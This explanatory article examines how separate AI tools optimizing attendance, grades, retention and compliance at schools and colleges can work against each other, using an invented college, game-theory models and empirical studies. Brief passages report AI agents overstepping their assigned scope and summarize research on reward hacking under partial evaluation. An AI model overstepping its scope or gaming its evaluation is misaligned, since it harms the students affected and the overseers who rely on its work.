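# Separate AI tools for separate metrics: what happens when a school or college optimizes attendance, grades, retention and compliance independently

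## What are these tools, and what does it mean that they are separate?

Schools and colleges judge themselves by numbers, or metrics, such as how many students attend, how many pass, how many return the next year and how often auditors find breaches of the rules. They now use AI tools to improve these metrics, and often buy or build a separate tool for each. The best-known kind is the early-warning system, which uses attendance, behaviour and course results to identify students at risk of failing or leaving and flags them as needing attention. Other tools send messages, recommend tutoring or check enrolment records against the law.

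Tools that each optimize a different metric may interfere with one another. Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing separate tools with coordinated ones, so most of the evidence on this is indirect. It is much easier to establish how the individual tools work, because institutions and vendors have published descriptions.

These tools are common in schools. In the June 2025 round of a monthly survey by the US National Center for Education Statistics, reproduced in Education Research Report's *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (2025), 62 percent of public schools used a tool that screens student-level data to identify students at risk. The survey's definition does not mention AI, so a spreadsheet with a cut-off could count. Education Week reported in 2024 that a large majority of US school districts had adopted early-warning systems, but it gave no figure. The 62 percent figure does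 not cover colleges or show how many schools run three or four tools side by side, which would be more useful to know.

### One college, four tools, one student

Take an invented example: Calder College, a public two-year college in the United States with 6,000 students. It runs four tools.

| Tool | What it reads | What it does | Owner | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Classroom check-ins | Texts a student after every second absence; flags anyone who has missed 10 percent of classes | Dean of students | Share of students chronically absent (missing 10 percent or more of class time) |
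| Grades | Gradebooks, quiz scores, logins to the course website | Predicts the final grade in each course; suggests tutoring or withdrawal | Academic affairs | Pass rate among students who finish a course |
| Retention | Past terms' results, credits, unpaid bills, advisers' notes | Predicts who will not return; puts the likeliest leavers on an adviser's list | Advising office | Retention: share of students still enrolled the next term |
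| Compliance | Registration, fee and financial-aid records | Checks records against funding rules; blocks registration or removes students from courses | Registrar | Number of rule breaches that auditors find |

Each of these has real counterparts. In England, according to the Department for Education's *Monitor your school attendance* user guide, a national service collects register data from schools' own systems twice a day and lists every pupil with ten or more school days of continuous unauthorised absence. Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction* gives two American college examples. At Northern Arizona University, teaching staff flag worries about attendance, participation and grades early in the term, and the alerts go to advisers. Georgia State University monitors hundreds of risk indicators for every undergraduate, down to missed quizzes and late tuition payments. (The magazine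 promotes a survey product in the same article, so its account of what the tools achieve deserves more caution than its account of what they read.)

Dana is a student in her second term at Calder who works evening shifts at a warehouse. She takes four three-credit courses, which total the twelve-credit minimum for her state grant. By the fifth week she has missed six of forty class meetings, has a mark of 54 percent in statistics, and owes the college $310. Each of the four tools responds to its own data as its owner intended. The attendance tool has texted her three times. The grades tool predicts that she will fail statistics and recommends that she either see a tutor or withdraw before the deadline. The retention tool puts her chance of leaving at 41 percent and places her on an adviser's list. The compliance tool has blocked her registration for next term until she pays.

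### From old records to a flag

In the oldest early-warning systems, which use no machine learning, staff choose a few indicators and a cut-off for each, such as one failed course or twenty days' absence, and the system flags any student who reaches a cut-off. Anyone with a spreadsheet can check such a system. *Machine-Learned School Dropout Early Warning at Scale* (Christie, Jarratt and colleagues, 2019) reports that all the widely used dropout systems worked this way until the mid-2010s.

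Christie and colleagues built a tool of the newer kind for Infinite Campus, a company that sells student record systems to American schools. They began with past records, one row for each student in each year, with about 70 predictors such as the share of class time attended, grades, behaviour incidents and changes of address. They then gave each row a label, the recorded outcome from which the model learns. They labelled a row "needs early warning" if the student dropped out, was expelled or had to repeat a year, in that year or later. They labelled it "does not need early warning" if the student had none of these outcomes and graduated. They left out rows where the final outcome was unknown, for instance because the student had moved to a school outside the company's system.

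That produced about 6.4 million labelled rows. The team trained the model on 45 percent of them, used 5 percent to decide when to stop training, and kept the other half to test it. For a current student, the model estimates the probability of the "needs early warning" label, and the company refreshes this score daily. In the team's tests, the model reached 0.941 on a standard measure of ranking, which means that it gives a randomly chosen student with that label a higher score than a randomly chosen student without it about 94 percent of the time. This figure is from 2019 and comes from a vendor testing its own product, but a model of this type can evidently sort students well.

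The score's meaning depends on the label. Suppose Calder trained its retention model on everyone who failed to re-enrol, including those who left for a four-year university. The model would then flag some of the college's strongest students, and those flags would be correct under that label. The score also doesn't estimate what effect help would have. Dana's 41 percent is a forecast about students whose records resemble hers, and it would be the same whether or not a phone call could keep her enrolled.

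A score becomes a flag when it crosses a threshold that somebody has chosen. In the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *EWIS Monitoring Tool*, a 2018 guide to the state's early-warning system, school staff decide whether to flag only students at high risk or also those at moderate risk. Workload matters at least as much as risk in this choice. Christie and colleagues put the average American school counsellor's caseload at 430 students. If Calder's advisers can see 600 students a term, the sensible threshold is the 600th-highest score. If that score is 0.35 this term, Dana gets an appointment, but in a term with more students in trouble, her same score might not be high enough.

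The response to a flag varies. In Massachusetts, a team of educators looks into the causes of a student's difficulties and assigns support, while Calder's attendance tool just sends the text. Even a good flag achieves little if the response is wrong or missing. Education Week described a study of one large urban district where flagging improved attendance for some students but not for those from low-income families.

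Many of these tools still end in a dashboard, a screen that staff have to open and act on. Newer products can take the action themselves. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Introduces Dots, AI Agents that Continue Working Between User Conversations* (2026) described AI agents that work through connected applications and continue an assignment while the user is away. Agents are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. OpenAI has also begun small pilots of specialist versions for organisations, each with its own identity and credentials for a defined responsibility. These are general office products, and the article gives no case of a college that lets them message students or alter records. Still, it is easy to imagine each of Calder's four offices acquiring one. Dana could then receive the texts, withdrawal forms, adviser bookings and registration blocks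 without any employee having seen two of them together. Supervision may also get harder with time, since OpenAI found in testing that agents overstepped their assigned scope more often as intervening tasks accumulated.

### Four kinds of separation

People who complain that an institution's tools are "not integrated" may mean any of four problems, and a college can have one without the others.

The plainest meaning of "separate" is that the tools share no data. Calder's attendance tool has no access to Dana's grades, and her adviser cannot see the texts. The Massachusetts tool is separate in this way because it has no link to a school's student information system, so staff must export files and load them by hand. Yet a single team sees attendance, behaviour and failed courses together in the tool and decides on the support for each student.

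Tools may also have different goals, even when the same organization offers them. The Indiana Department of Education's *2024 2025 Chronic Absenteeism Data* lists two dashboards that the department offers: an Attendance Insights Dashboard, which tracks attendance and chronic absence, and an Early Warning Dashboard for students at risk of not graduating. Different goals need not cause trouble here, since students who attend more are generally more likely to graduate, but they become a problem when a step that improves one number worsens another.

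When actions conflict, an institution needs a rule for which one takes priority, and it can lack that rule even when it has all the relevant data. Georgia State used to drop more than 1,000 otherwise successful students each term because they owed small sums, Insight Into Academia reported. State policy required the university to take students with unpaid balances off course rosters in the first week. The university's analytics showed that most of these students were on track to graduate, but it still dropped them by default until 2011, when it began to clear such balances with small grants.

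Lastly, the tools may have no common owner. At Calder the lowest-ranking person with authority over all four is the president, who will not look into a $310 debt. Sharing data does not solve this problem. Northern Arizona has combined records of students' contacts with advising, tutoring, outreach and administrative offices in one system. Staff can see what other offices have done, but the system does not by itself give anyone the power to overrule those offices.

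Integration and coordination are different remedies for separate tools. Integration joins the tools' data or software into one system, while coordination means that a person or a rule decides what the tools may do together. A college could buy a single platform and still have four offices using it to pursue four different metrics. It could also leave the software alone and have the four offices review one list of students every Monday, which would be coordination with hardly any integration.

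### Goodhart's law and England's attendance targets

Even a tool used on its own can mislead because of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well when people turn it into a target. In a school year of 180 days, for example, a student counts as chronically absent after missing 18 days. Suppose one student is heading for 19 missed days and another for 60. Reducing the first student's absences to 17 may take only a phone call, and it removes that student from the count. Reducing the second student's to 40 would restore twenty days of teaching but leave the count unchanged. A school under pressure to lower its count therefore has a strong incentive to focus on the first student, and a tool that ranks students by how close they are to the threshold will put that student ahead of the second. *Councils set statutory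 ‘school readiness’ targets* (Kenney, 2026) reports a similar warning from experts about targets for young children in England, which they said could lead councils to "end up hitting the target but missing the point". The targets are too new to test that prediction.

England has also brought AI into setting attendance targets. Schools Week's *AI to set minimum attendance targets for all schools* reported the plan in November 2025, and the Department for Education's announcement, *Education Secretary sets roadmap to improve attendance levels*, describes the minimum targets as "AI-powered". The Schools Week report is right in outline, but the AI does less than the headline suggests, and the targets are for mainstream schools rather than all schools.

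The choice of comparison schools is the part that involves machine learning. According to the Department for Education's *Attendance reports using similar schools*, a model runs once a year to predict individual pupils' attendance. The department then discards the predictions and keeps only the information about which factors mattered most. It combines this information with other factors it considers important and calculates a distance between every pair of schools by squaring and weighting the difference on each factor, adding the results and taking the square root. The 20 nearest schools become a school's comparison group. According to *Pupils* (Bailey, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, the target combines national data with a comparison between the school's attendance in the previous year and that of similar schools. Neither document gives the formula for the target.

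The targets were only indicative in 2025/26. They were to apply formally from 2026/27 as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to the minister's letter to school governors (NGA's *Minister for Early Education writes to governors and trustees about school attendance*, 2025). The letter set expectations one year at a time, whereas the Department for Education's newer help page, *Monitor your school attendance*, gives each school an improvement to reach by the end of 2028/29.

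People disagree about how much pressure the targets will put on schools. According to the help page, the target is not an accountability measure, and the department does not share it with Ofsted, the schools inspectorate. Schools that miss it by a wide margin, or repeatedly, are directed to support. The Association of School and College Leaders objected that many causes of absence are outside a school's control and that individual targets simply add pressure. Murphy (2026), in *School attendance targets 2026*, a law firm's briefing, advised schools not to mistake the light start for low stakes and expected consistent underperformance to lead to escalation. If the lawyers are right, Goodhart's law could apply to the targets.

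Separate models are also accumulating in England. *Similar schools model for attainment overview* describes the government's second similar-schools model, which compares exam and test results. *Councils ordered to improve tracking of ‘phantom NEETs’* (Whittaker, 2026) reports plans for a further tool to flag teenagers at risk of dropping out. Ofsted's inspection materials have referred to the attainment comparisons since September 2026, so a head teacher now has results from one model that inspectors see and a target from another that they do not receive.

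## How can each tool succeed while the institution does worse?

Separate tools can leave an institution worse off even when every metric measures what it should and every tool improves its own metric. This problem is different from Goodhart's law, which concerns a single tool and a misleading number. A tool's action may have a spillover, which is a good or bad effect on another tool's metric. It may also use up shared capacity, the limited staff time and student attention that all the tools draw on. The case for both mechanisms is theoretical, consisting of arithmetic and economic models that nobody seems to have fitted to data on these tools. It can establish the conditions under which harm would occur, but not how common those conditions are.

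### Two tools that work against each other

If Dana takes the grades tool's suggestion and drops statistics, she no longer counts among the students who finish the course, so the pass rate goes up. She also falls from twelve credits to nine and loses her state grant, which makes her less likely to come back next term. The retention tool can lower the pass rate, because advisers persuade struggling students to stay and some of them then fail courses they would otherwise have left.

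Let x₁ be the intensity of the grades tool (how readily it suggests withdrawal) and x₂ the intensity of the retention tool, with zero meaning that the tool is off. Suppose the metrics change like this, in invented points on a common scale:

Change in metric 1 (pass rate) = 4x₁ − x₁²/2 − 3x₂

Change in metric 2 (retention) = 4x₂ − x₂²/2 − 3x₁

The first term is a tool's direct benefit to its own metric. The squared term represents diminishing returns, since the earliest suggestions go to students with no hope of passing and later ones go to students who might have narrowly passed. The last term is the spillover, where each unit of one tool's intensity lowers the other metric by 3 points.

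Academic affairs controls x₁ and is judged only on the pass rate. An extra unit of intensity adds 4 − x₁ points to that metric, so the office raises x₁ until it reaches 4, where the gain is 16 − 8 = 8 points. The advising office's actions don't change this choice, because the 3x₂ term is the same for every value of x₁. Setting x₁ to 4 also lowers retention by 12 points. The same calculation leads the advising office to set x₂ to 4. Each metric gains 8 points from its own tool and loses 12 to the other, so both end up 4 points lower than they would be with no tools.

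Someone responsible for both metrics would subtract the 3 points of damage that each unit of x₁ does to the other metric. An extra unit of x₁ is then worth 4 − x₁ − 3, which reaches zero at x₁ = 1. With both tools at 1, each metric rises by 4 − 0.5 − 3 = 0.5 points.

| Setting | Pass rate | Retention | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tools off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grades tool at 4, retention tool off | +8 | −12 | −4 |
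| Both tools at 4 | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| Both tools at 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

Suppose Calder pilots the grades tool before paying for it and records only the pass rate. If the retention tool is off, the pass rate rises from 0 to +8. If the retention tool is already running at 4, the pass rate rises from −12 to −4, also a gain of 8. A large randomized trial with perfect data would show the same gain, and the figure would be correct. The error is treating a gain on one metric as a gain for the college. The advising office's pilot would also show a gain of 8 points, so the president would have two accurate reports of gains totaling 16 points while the college loses 8.

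Each office has a reason to keep its tool running even when both know they would be better off without either tool. If academic affairs alone switched its tool off, its metric would fall from −4 to −12. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Recording retention during the grades pilot would at least reveal the 12-point loss. That extra measurement is enough in this example because the spillover is the same at every setting of the other tool. If the tools changed each other's effects, Calder would also have to test them together.

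Adding the two metrics together assumes that a point of each is worth the same. A college that valued a point of pass rate more than one and a half times as much as a point of retention would be content to run the grades tool alone at 4. But no weighting could justify running both tools at 4, because that lowers both metrics.

The size of the spillover matters more. If the spillover is s instead of 3, the offices still choose 4 and each metric changes by 8 − 4s, so the tools do net harm only if s is greater than 2, half the initial direct benefit. At s = 1, each metric gains 4 points, compared with 4.5 under the joint best. The separate offices fall short of the joint best by s²/2 points on each metric, so doubling the spillover quadruples the shortfall. This holds for s up to 4, beyond which the best course is to switch both tools off. An institution with small spillovers loses very little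 by letting each office work separately, and a committee to coordinate them could easily take more effort than the improvement would be worth.

### When the spillover helps

Spillovers can also be positive. A student who attends class more often will probably learn more, and a student who is passing has more reason to attend. For Calder's attendance and grades tools, a spillover of +3 may therefore be a more sensible guess than the −3 in the earlier example.

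The two offices still choose an intensity of 4, because neither counts the spillover, and each metric gains 8 + 12 = 20 points. Someone in charge of both would value an extra unit at 4 − x + 3 and choose 7, where each metric gains 24.5. So the separate tools succeed and the college does well too, though it would do better if both offices used their tools more.

A pilot that measured only one metric would mislead here too, but in the opposite direction. At an intensity of 7, the attendance tool raises attendance by only 3.5 points, compared with 8 points at an intensity of 4. The dean of students would conclude that the tool was sending too many texts and cut it back, which would lower the pass rate. Conflict is therefore only one possible result of separating the tools, and an institution needs evidence about particular pairs of metrics to know which result to expect.

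### Four tools and sixty conversations

Tools with compatible goals can still compete for staff time. Suppose Calder's staff can hold 60 conversations with students each week and each of the four tools raises 40 flags. Staff have no common scale for comparing a 41 percent chance of leaving with six missed classes or a $310 debt, so they work through the 160 flags in random order. Each flag has a 60 in 160 chance of leading to a conversation, so each tool's flags lead to 15 conversations on average.

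One office then lowers its threshold, and its tool raises 80 flags, bringing the total to 200. That tool's share of the conversations rises to 80/200 × 60 = 24, while each of the others drops to 12. If the other three offices also double their flags, the total reaches 320 and each tool's share returns to 15.

The offices end up worse off than when they started, because a lower threshold lets in weaker cases. Suppose half of a tool's first 40 flags identify a real need, but only a fifth of the next 40 do. At first, half of the 60 conversations, or 30, are useful. After every office doubles its flags, each tool's 80 flags include 20 + 8 = 28 real needs, or 35 percent, so only 21 of the 60 conversations are useful. Staff do the same amount of work but reach nine fewer students who need them.

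Calder could not prevent this by judging each tool on useful conversations, at least with these numbers. When the first office doubles its flags, its useful conversations rise from 7.5 to 8.4, while the other three offices' combined total falls from 22.5 to 18. An office gains by doubling whatever the other three do. While the others stay at 40 flags, extra flags increase an office's useful conversations if more than one in eight identifies a real need, but they increase the college's total only if more than half do.

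*Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) models this problem formally for junk mail. Firms send messages to a consumer who cannot tell in advance which ones are worth opening. If n messages arrive and the consumer examines φ of them at random, each has a φ/n chance of being read. A firm sends its message as long as that chance, multiplied by its profit from being read, covers the cost of sending. No firm accounts for how its message lowers the others' chances, so together they overuse the consumer's attention, much as fishing fleets overfish an open sea.

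In Anderson and de Palma's main model, unlike at Calder, each firm sends at most one message and the number of firms varies. The consumer also decides how many messages to examine, depending on their average quality. Calder's fixed 60 conversations are closer to Van Zandt's *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (2004), where receivers have a set capacity and overload occurs because senders compete for it. If advisers behave like Anderson and de Palma's consumer, assuming a fixed 60 is too optimistic, because advisers who find that only 35 percent of flags lead to anything may start to ignore some of them. Anderson and de Palma mention that 46 percent of bulk mail in the United States went unopened, which is decent evidence that people ration attention but doesn't show how advisers treat flags.

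The damage also depends on staff working through the flags in random order. If they could see which 40 flags each tool ranked highest, they could deal with those first, and the extra flags would do no harm. The problem would also disappear if staff had time for 320 conversations a week, because doubling the flags would then uncover 112 real needs instead of 80.

Raising a flag takes almost no effort in this example, but Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, considers agents that must pay to compete for a resource. Each agent receives a share of a fixed resource in proportion to its bid, and pays for the bid from limited funds that it also needs to use its share. Suppose each Calder office has ten staff hours a week to divide between writing referrals and following them up. If every office spends two hours on referrals,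 each gets a quarter of the advisers' time and has eight hours left for follow-up. If every office spends five hours, each still gets a quarter but has only five hours left. Manheim argues that this waste can occur even when all the agents have identical goals, so the offices needn't be selfish.

### What a reward for one task does to the others

Economists studied such conflicts before the AI tools existed. In the usual model, a principal sets the rewards and an agent, usually a person, does the work on the principal's behalf. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when the agent has several tasks and the principal can measure some better than others. One of their main examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative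 thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. Some teachers might even cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention one in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to students to improve a performance rating.

Their teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. If the test is perfectly accurate, their formula for the best reward becomes:

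Reward for basic skills = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's private cost of effort, is the amount of effort on thinking that the teacher drops for each extra unit put into basic skills. If B₁ is 4, B₂ is 6 and the ratio is one half, the right reward for basic skills is 4 − (6 × ½) = 1. A school that looked only at basic skills would set the reward at 4 and get too much test preparation. The same calculation brought the joint best down to 1 for Calder's two tools.

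The ratio is negative when work on one task makes the other easier for the teacher. The best reward then rises above 4, as it does with a helpful spillover. If the ratio is large enough, the best reward for a valuable task falls below zero. An inaccurate test and a teacher who dislikes risk each weaken the best reward.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result concerns an extreme case. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worth nothing. Because the builder can shift attention freely between speed and care, any reward for speed, however small, leads the builder to neglect care entirely. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage with no bonus. This works if people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks, which Holmstrom and Milgrom assume. That is plausible for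 builders and teachers, but an optimizing program has nothing to optimize without a metric, so the fixed-wage solution applies less well to AI tools than the problem does.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the same theory to AI agents. In its model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which are evaluated. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real objective, drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, only one is evaluated, at its true weight, and λ is one half. The evaluated dimension then has an effective weight of 1 and the other 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into the evaluated dimension, although an even split would be best.

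Wang and Huang prove that an agent of this kind will tend to put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. They call this result inevitable, which it is under their assumptions. One of these is that effort on one dimension never improves another. But where attendance raises grades, a tool that pursued attendance alone could improve both.

They also point out that the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of tools. Four tools make six pairs, and eight make 28. Their argument is about a single AI agent with many software tools, but the arithmetic is the same for a college that buys systems one at a time. Each new system adds one metric and forms an untested pair with every system the college already has.

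Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also contains a good argument for separating tasks. They find that when a firm can divide many small tasks between two workers, the workers should not share responsibility for any of them. One worker should have strong rewards and do the tasks that are easy to measure, and the other should have weak rewards and do the rest. Strong rewards then cannot draw the first worker's attention away from the tasks that are hard to measure, because the second worker is doing them. On this view, Calder was right to give each metric its own tool.

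However, this argument holds only if each worker has a separate supply of attention. Calder's tools run on separate software but rely on the same advisers and students. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that their model exaggerates a firm's freedom to group tasks, and they conclude more broadly that "incentive problems must be analyzed in totality". Their empirical support comes mostly from business. Among electronics firms, for example, difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff. That fits the theory, which predicts weaker bonuses for employees than for independent agents, but it does not test AI tools in a college.

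### Four offices and one adviser

The worker in those models has one boss, but an adviser at Calder in effect has four, because each office can use its tool to send the adviser work. Economists call this common agency. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) presents a general model of it. Its examples include brand managers who answer to both a marketing and a finance vice-president, and government agencies that pursue their own narrow mandates at the expense of other agencies' mandates.

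In the model, several principals simultaneously announce what they will pay the agent for each possible outcome, without consulting each other. The agent, who cares only about the total payment, then chooses an action. The principals all see the outcome but not the action.

The principals do better than one might expect. Together, they pay the lowest amount that would induce whatever action the agent takes. They can also get the action they would have chosen as a single body if the agent doesn't mind risk, has no preference among the actions, or already prefers the action that suits the principals jointly. This is because each principal can offset the others' offers, so they in effect negotiate with each other through the agent. If marketing rewards an action that costs finance more than it earns for marketing, finance can offer the agent more to do something else.

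Outside those conditions, separate principals generally do worse than cooperating ones. This happens if the agent dislikes risk and the principals must tie pay to uncertain outcomes to get the effort they want. (Bernheim and Whinston's proof assumes that the agent responds smoothly to small changes in pay.) When the agent's only choice is how hard to work, the agent usually works too little. As with helpful spillovers, each principal does too little to encourage effort, because each of J principals weighs only a 1/J share of the benefit of extra effort against the full extra cost. Suppose a little more effort from an adviser would bring the four offices 8 points of benefit in total and would take 3 points' worth of incentives to obtain. A single body would provide those incentives, but each office compares its 2-point share of the benefit with the full 3 points and declines.

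The favourable results depend on two conditions that Calder doesn't meet. Its offices can't outbid each other, because the advising office has nothing to offer academic affairs, or its software, in return for fewer withdrawal suggestions. The offices also don't all observe the same outcomes, because each sees only its own data. This is why the first worked example goes wrong, since nothing passes the 12-point loss back to the office that causes it. Bernheim and Whinston suggest that a body above the principals could correct their incentives, as long as it never deals with the agent directly.

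*Incentives in Common Agency* combines the two theories in a model of one agent with several tasks and several principals who disagree about them. It describes how contingent monitoring, which takes place only under certain conditions, could lead the agent to treat the tasks as complements. This works if the agent's aversion to risk falls fast enough as the agent grows richer. That may be true of an adviser, but the condition has no obvious meaning for software.

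### A limit that no single office can see

Tools can clash even when an institution wants the same thing from all of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses cases in which one owner deploys several AI agents for a common purpose and each works well alone, but their strategies are incompatible. At Calder, either the grades tool or the retention tool could arrange help for Dana in statistics. She would hear from neither if the designers of each tool assumed the other would do it, and she would get two appointments if they assumed it would not. Testing each tool on its own would not reveal the problem.

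Manheim describes a more dangerous version, in which several optimizers together push a system past a limit. Each agent controls one quantity, which is also its metric. The shared goal equals a constant *a* plus the total of all the quantities, up to a threshold *T* for that total. Above *T*, the goal equals *a* minus the total.

Suppose the quantity is the number of messages that each of Calder's four tools sends a student in a month, and T is the total beyond which students mute the college altogether. Let a be 10 and T be 14. When each tool sends three messages, the total is 12 and the goal is 22. One office increases its messages to four, raising the total to 13 and the goal to 23. A second office does the same, and the goal rises to 24. After these two successes, a third office makes the same change. The total reaches 15 and the goal drops to −5.

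No tool's metric has fallen at any stage, partly because Manheim's metrics count the agents' own activity, as colleges do when they count messages sent or students contacted. A metric such as attendance might show the collapse if students who muted the texts also stopped coming to class. In a related model of Manheim's, the metric and the goal agree up to a certain point and diverge beyond it, and no agent is strong enough to reach that point alone.

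Manheim compares the threshold to overfishing, where each fleet sees only its local waters and the whole stock collapses. Manheim also mentions a real case in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. The case shows that very basic software can interact badly, though the cause was a runaway loop and the price had no hidden limit to cross.

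The sudden drop at T is an assumption, and Manheim calls the models deliberately simplified. Students may well lose patience gradually, which would give the offices some warning. But an office that looked only at its own records could not work out where the limit was, because it would count three or four messages whether the total was 12 or 15. To find the limit, somebody at Calder would have to add up the messages from all the offices.

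## Do attendance, grades, retention and compliance conflict in practice?

The spillovers of −3 and +3 in the worked examples were invented. Measuring a real one requires recording what happens to one metric when an institution tries to change another. Economists have done this several times in schools and colleges, but the change usually came from a new rule or a lenient teacher rather than software, so most of the evidence is from a related setting. Only two of the studies below tested software that reads students' records and sends messages, and neither tested it alongside a second tool with a different owner.

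### Easier grades, more absence

In 2014, North Carolina required its public high schools to adopt a more lenient grading scale. According to FutureEd's *Easing Academic Standards Hurts Struggling Students*, the mark needed for an A fell from 93 to 90 and the pass mark fell from 70 to 60. *The Unintended Consequences of Academic Leniency*, by Bowden, Rodriguez and Weingarten, found that students' grade averages rose but their test results did not, and that students missed more school even though the new scale set no rule about attendance.

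The method compares children born just before the cut-off date for starting school with children born just after it, who reach ninth grade a year later. Among children born in 2000, the first group reached ninth grade in the last year of the old scale and the second in the first year of the new one. The two groups might differ anyway, so the economists subtracted the gap between equivalent groups in earlier years, when everyone had the old scale.

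Their later *Supplemental Appendix* reports that grade averages rose by 0.127 points on a four-point scale and absence rose by 1.26 days a year. Percentage marks in mathematics fell by 1.7 points, so students were getting higher letter grades for slightly lower marks. The margin of error for the increase in absence is about 0.4 to 2.1 days. When Bowden and colleagues added later years to the comparison, the estimate fell to 0.6 days and could have been zero. The increase in absence is probably real, but it is less than one percent of a school year.

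It is less clear which students stayed away. The 2023 version of the paper attributed all the extra absence to low-ability students and all the gains in grades to high-ability students. Alegria (2024), in a university news article, quotes Rodriguez describing the same pattern. In the later appendix, grades rise by similar amounts in the bottom, middle and top thirds. The extra absence is clearest in the middle third, at 2.1 days, while the top third shows none. The estimate for the bottom third, 1.6 days, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

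Bowden and colleagues explain the behaviour with a model in which students care about their letter grade, not the percentage behind it. A student heading for 68 was two points short of a pass under the old scale and had good reason to attend, but passes with eight points to spare under the new one. Leniency could also encourage effort. A student with 54, Dana's mark in statistics, might have given up when a pass was sixteen points away, but may think six points are worth working for.

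Studies of individual teachers also link lenient grading to absence. Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026), in *Easy A's, Less Pay*, estimated how generously high school teachers in Los Angeles and Maryland graded, allowing for their students' test scores and earlier grades. Students whose mathematics and English teachers were one standard deviation more generous than average missed an extra 0.1 percentage points of school days the next year, or about a fifth of a day. Gershenson, Holt and Tyner (2024), in *Making the grade*, studied Algebra I classes from 2006 to 2016 and found that students of tougher graders learned more in that class and in later mathematics. Those students were also slightly less likely to build up unexcused absences, according to LA School Report.

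These effects on attendance are all small, and researchers needed tens or hundreds of thousands of records to detect them. An academic affairs office that eased its grading could slightly lower the attendance that the dean of students is responsible for, without either of them noticing.

### Stricter attendance, better grades

Pushing attendance seems to have a better effect on grades. From the 2016/17 school year, Norwegian high school students who missed more than 10 percent of the hours in a course without a medical excuse could not receive a final grade in it. Baker, Drange and Gjefsen (2022), in *An Evaluation of a National Program to Reduce Student Absenteeism*, used records for every high school student in the country, from three years before the rule to three years after. They compared these students with tenth graders, who were still in lower secondary school and not subject to the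 rule.

Total absence fell by 21 to 28 percent, and chronic absence, defined as the equivalent of 15 full days or more, fell by 29 to 39 percent. Most students changed their behaviour enough to avoid the penalty, so there was little sign that the rule had raised attendance while leaving many students without grades. Teacher-awarded grades rose in the groups that had been absent most and whose attendance had improved most.

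Both results warrant a little caution. Teachers may give some credit just for turning up, so higher grades need not mean more learning. Students could also have up to ten days of documented absence a year erased from their records, and Baker and colleagues could not exclude the possibility that the rule affected how often students did this. In the later years of the academic track, the effect shrank after the first year. The economists suspect that students learned to spread their absences over several courses, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

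Still, attendance and achievement generally go together. In *The Causal Effect of Student Absences Post Pandemic*, Yaow, Gershenson and colleagues (2026) used data from Maryland, North Carolina and a large urban district, and found that ten absences lowered mathematics scores in elementary and middle school by 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations. In Maryland, ten absences in tenth grade lowered the chance of graduating from high school by 3 percentage points, even after the pandemic had weakened the link. So an attendance tool should also improve grades, but probably only slightly. At the rate they found, a tool that cut a student's absences by two days a year would raise mathematics scores by about 0.01 standard deviations.

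North Carolina has since moved in the opposite direction from Norway. Many of its high schools used to fail students who missed more than about ten classes in a semester, whatever their marks. The state ended this practice starting in the 2025–26 school year, according to GoFoothills' *NC bans high schools from failing students* (2025), although schools can still punish absence in other ways. The change makes grades a better record of what students can do, but it removes the kind of incentive that worked in Norway. Nobody seems to have published figures on attendance since the change.

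### Grades, degrees and learning

Grades and completion can rise together without students learning any more. In the United States, 52.0 percent of students who started college in 1991 graduated within six years, compared with 59.7 percent of those who started in 2010. Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* that better preparation probably didn't cause the increase, because colleges were enrolling a larger share of high school graduates while 17-year-olds' scores on national tests had hardly changed since the 1970s.

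But college grades had risen. The economists compared two national surveys of students due to finish high school in 1992 and in 2004. They worked out how strongly various factors predicted graduation and how much each had changed. The rise in first-year grades accounted for 95 percent of the rise in graduation.

That figure relies on the fact that students with higher grades have always been more likely to graduate, but getting a higher grade because standards have slipped may not make a student more likely to graduate. There is stronger evidence that standards did slip. At one public liberal arts college, two required science courses used identical final exams in different years, and students with the same exam score received higher course grades in later years.

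*Easy A's, Less Pay* provides some evidence about cause, though for high schools. It separates a teacher's tendency to give higher grades across the board from a tendency to give a D instead of an F, two kinds of generosity that usually occur together. Each figure below is for mathematics and English teachers who are, on average, one standard deviation more generous.

| Outcome | Higher grades across the board | More passes |
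|---|---|---|
| Next year's test scores (Los Angeles) | Down by about 0.02 standard deviations | No clear change |
| Graduating from high school within five years | Down 0.8 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.1 in Maryland | Up 0.5 points in Los Angeles and 0.2 in Maryland |
| Bachelor's degree within six years of expected high school graduation (Maryland) | No clear change | Down 0.3 points |
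| Yearly earnings in the six years after expected graduation (Maryland) | Down by $56 to $145 | Up slightly in the first three years |

Passing more students therefore helps them graduate, because a student who fails a required course has to repeat it, while general generosity makes graduation less likely by giving students less reason to study. Calder's pass rate depends on the line between passing and failing, so a grades office that pressed lecturers to pass more students might well improve retention too. The president would see both numbers rise, though neither measures whether students learned anything.

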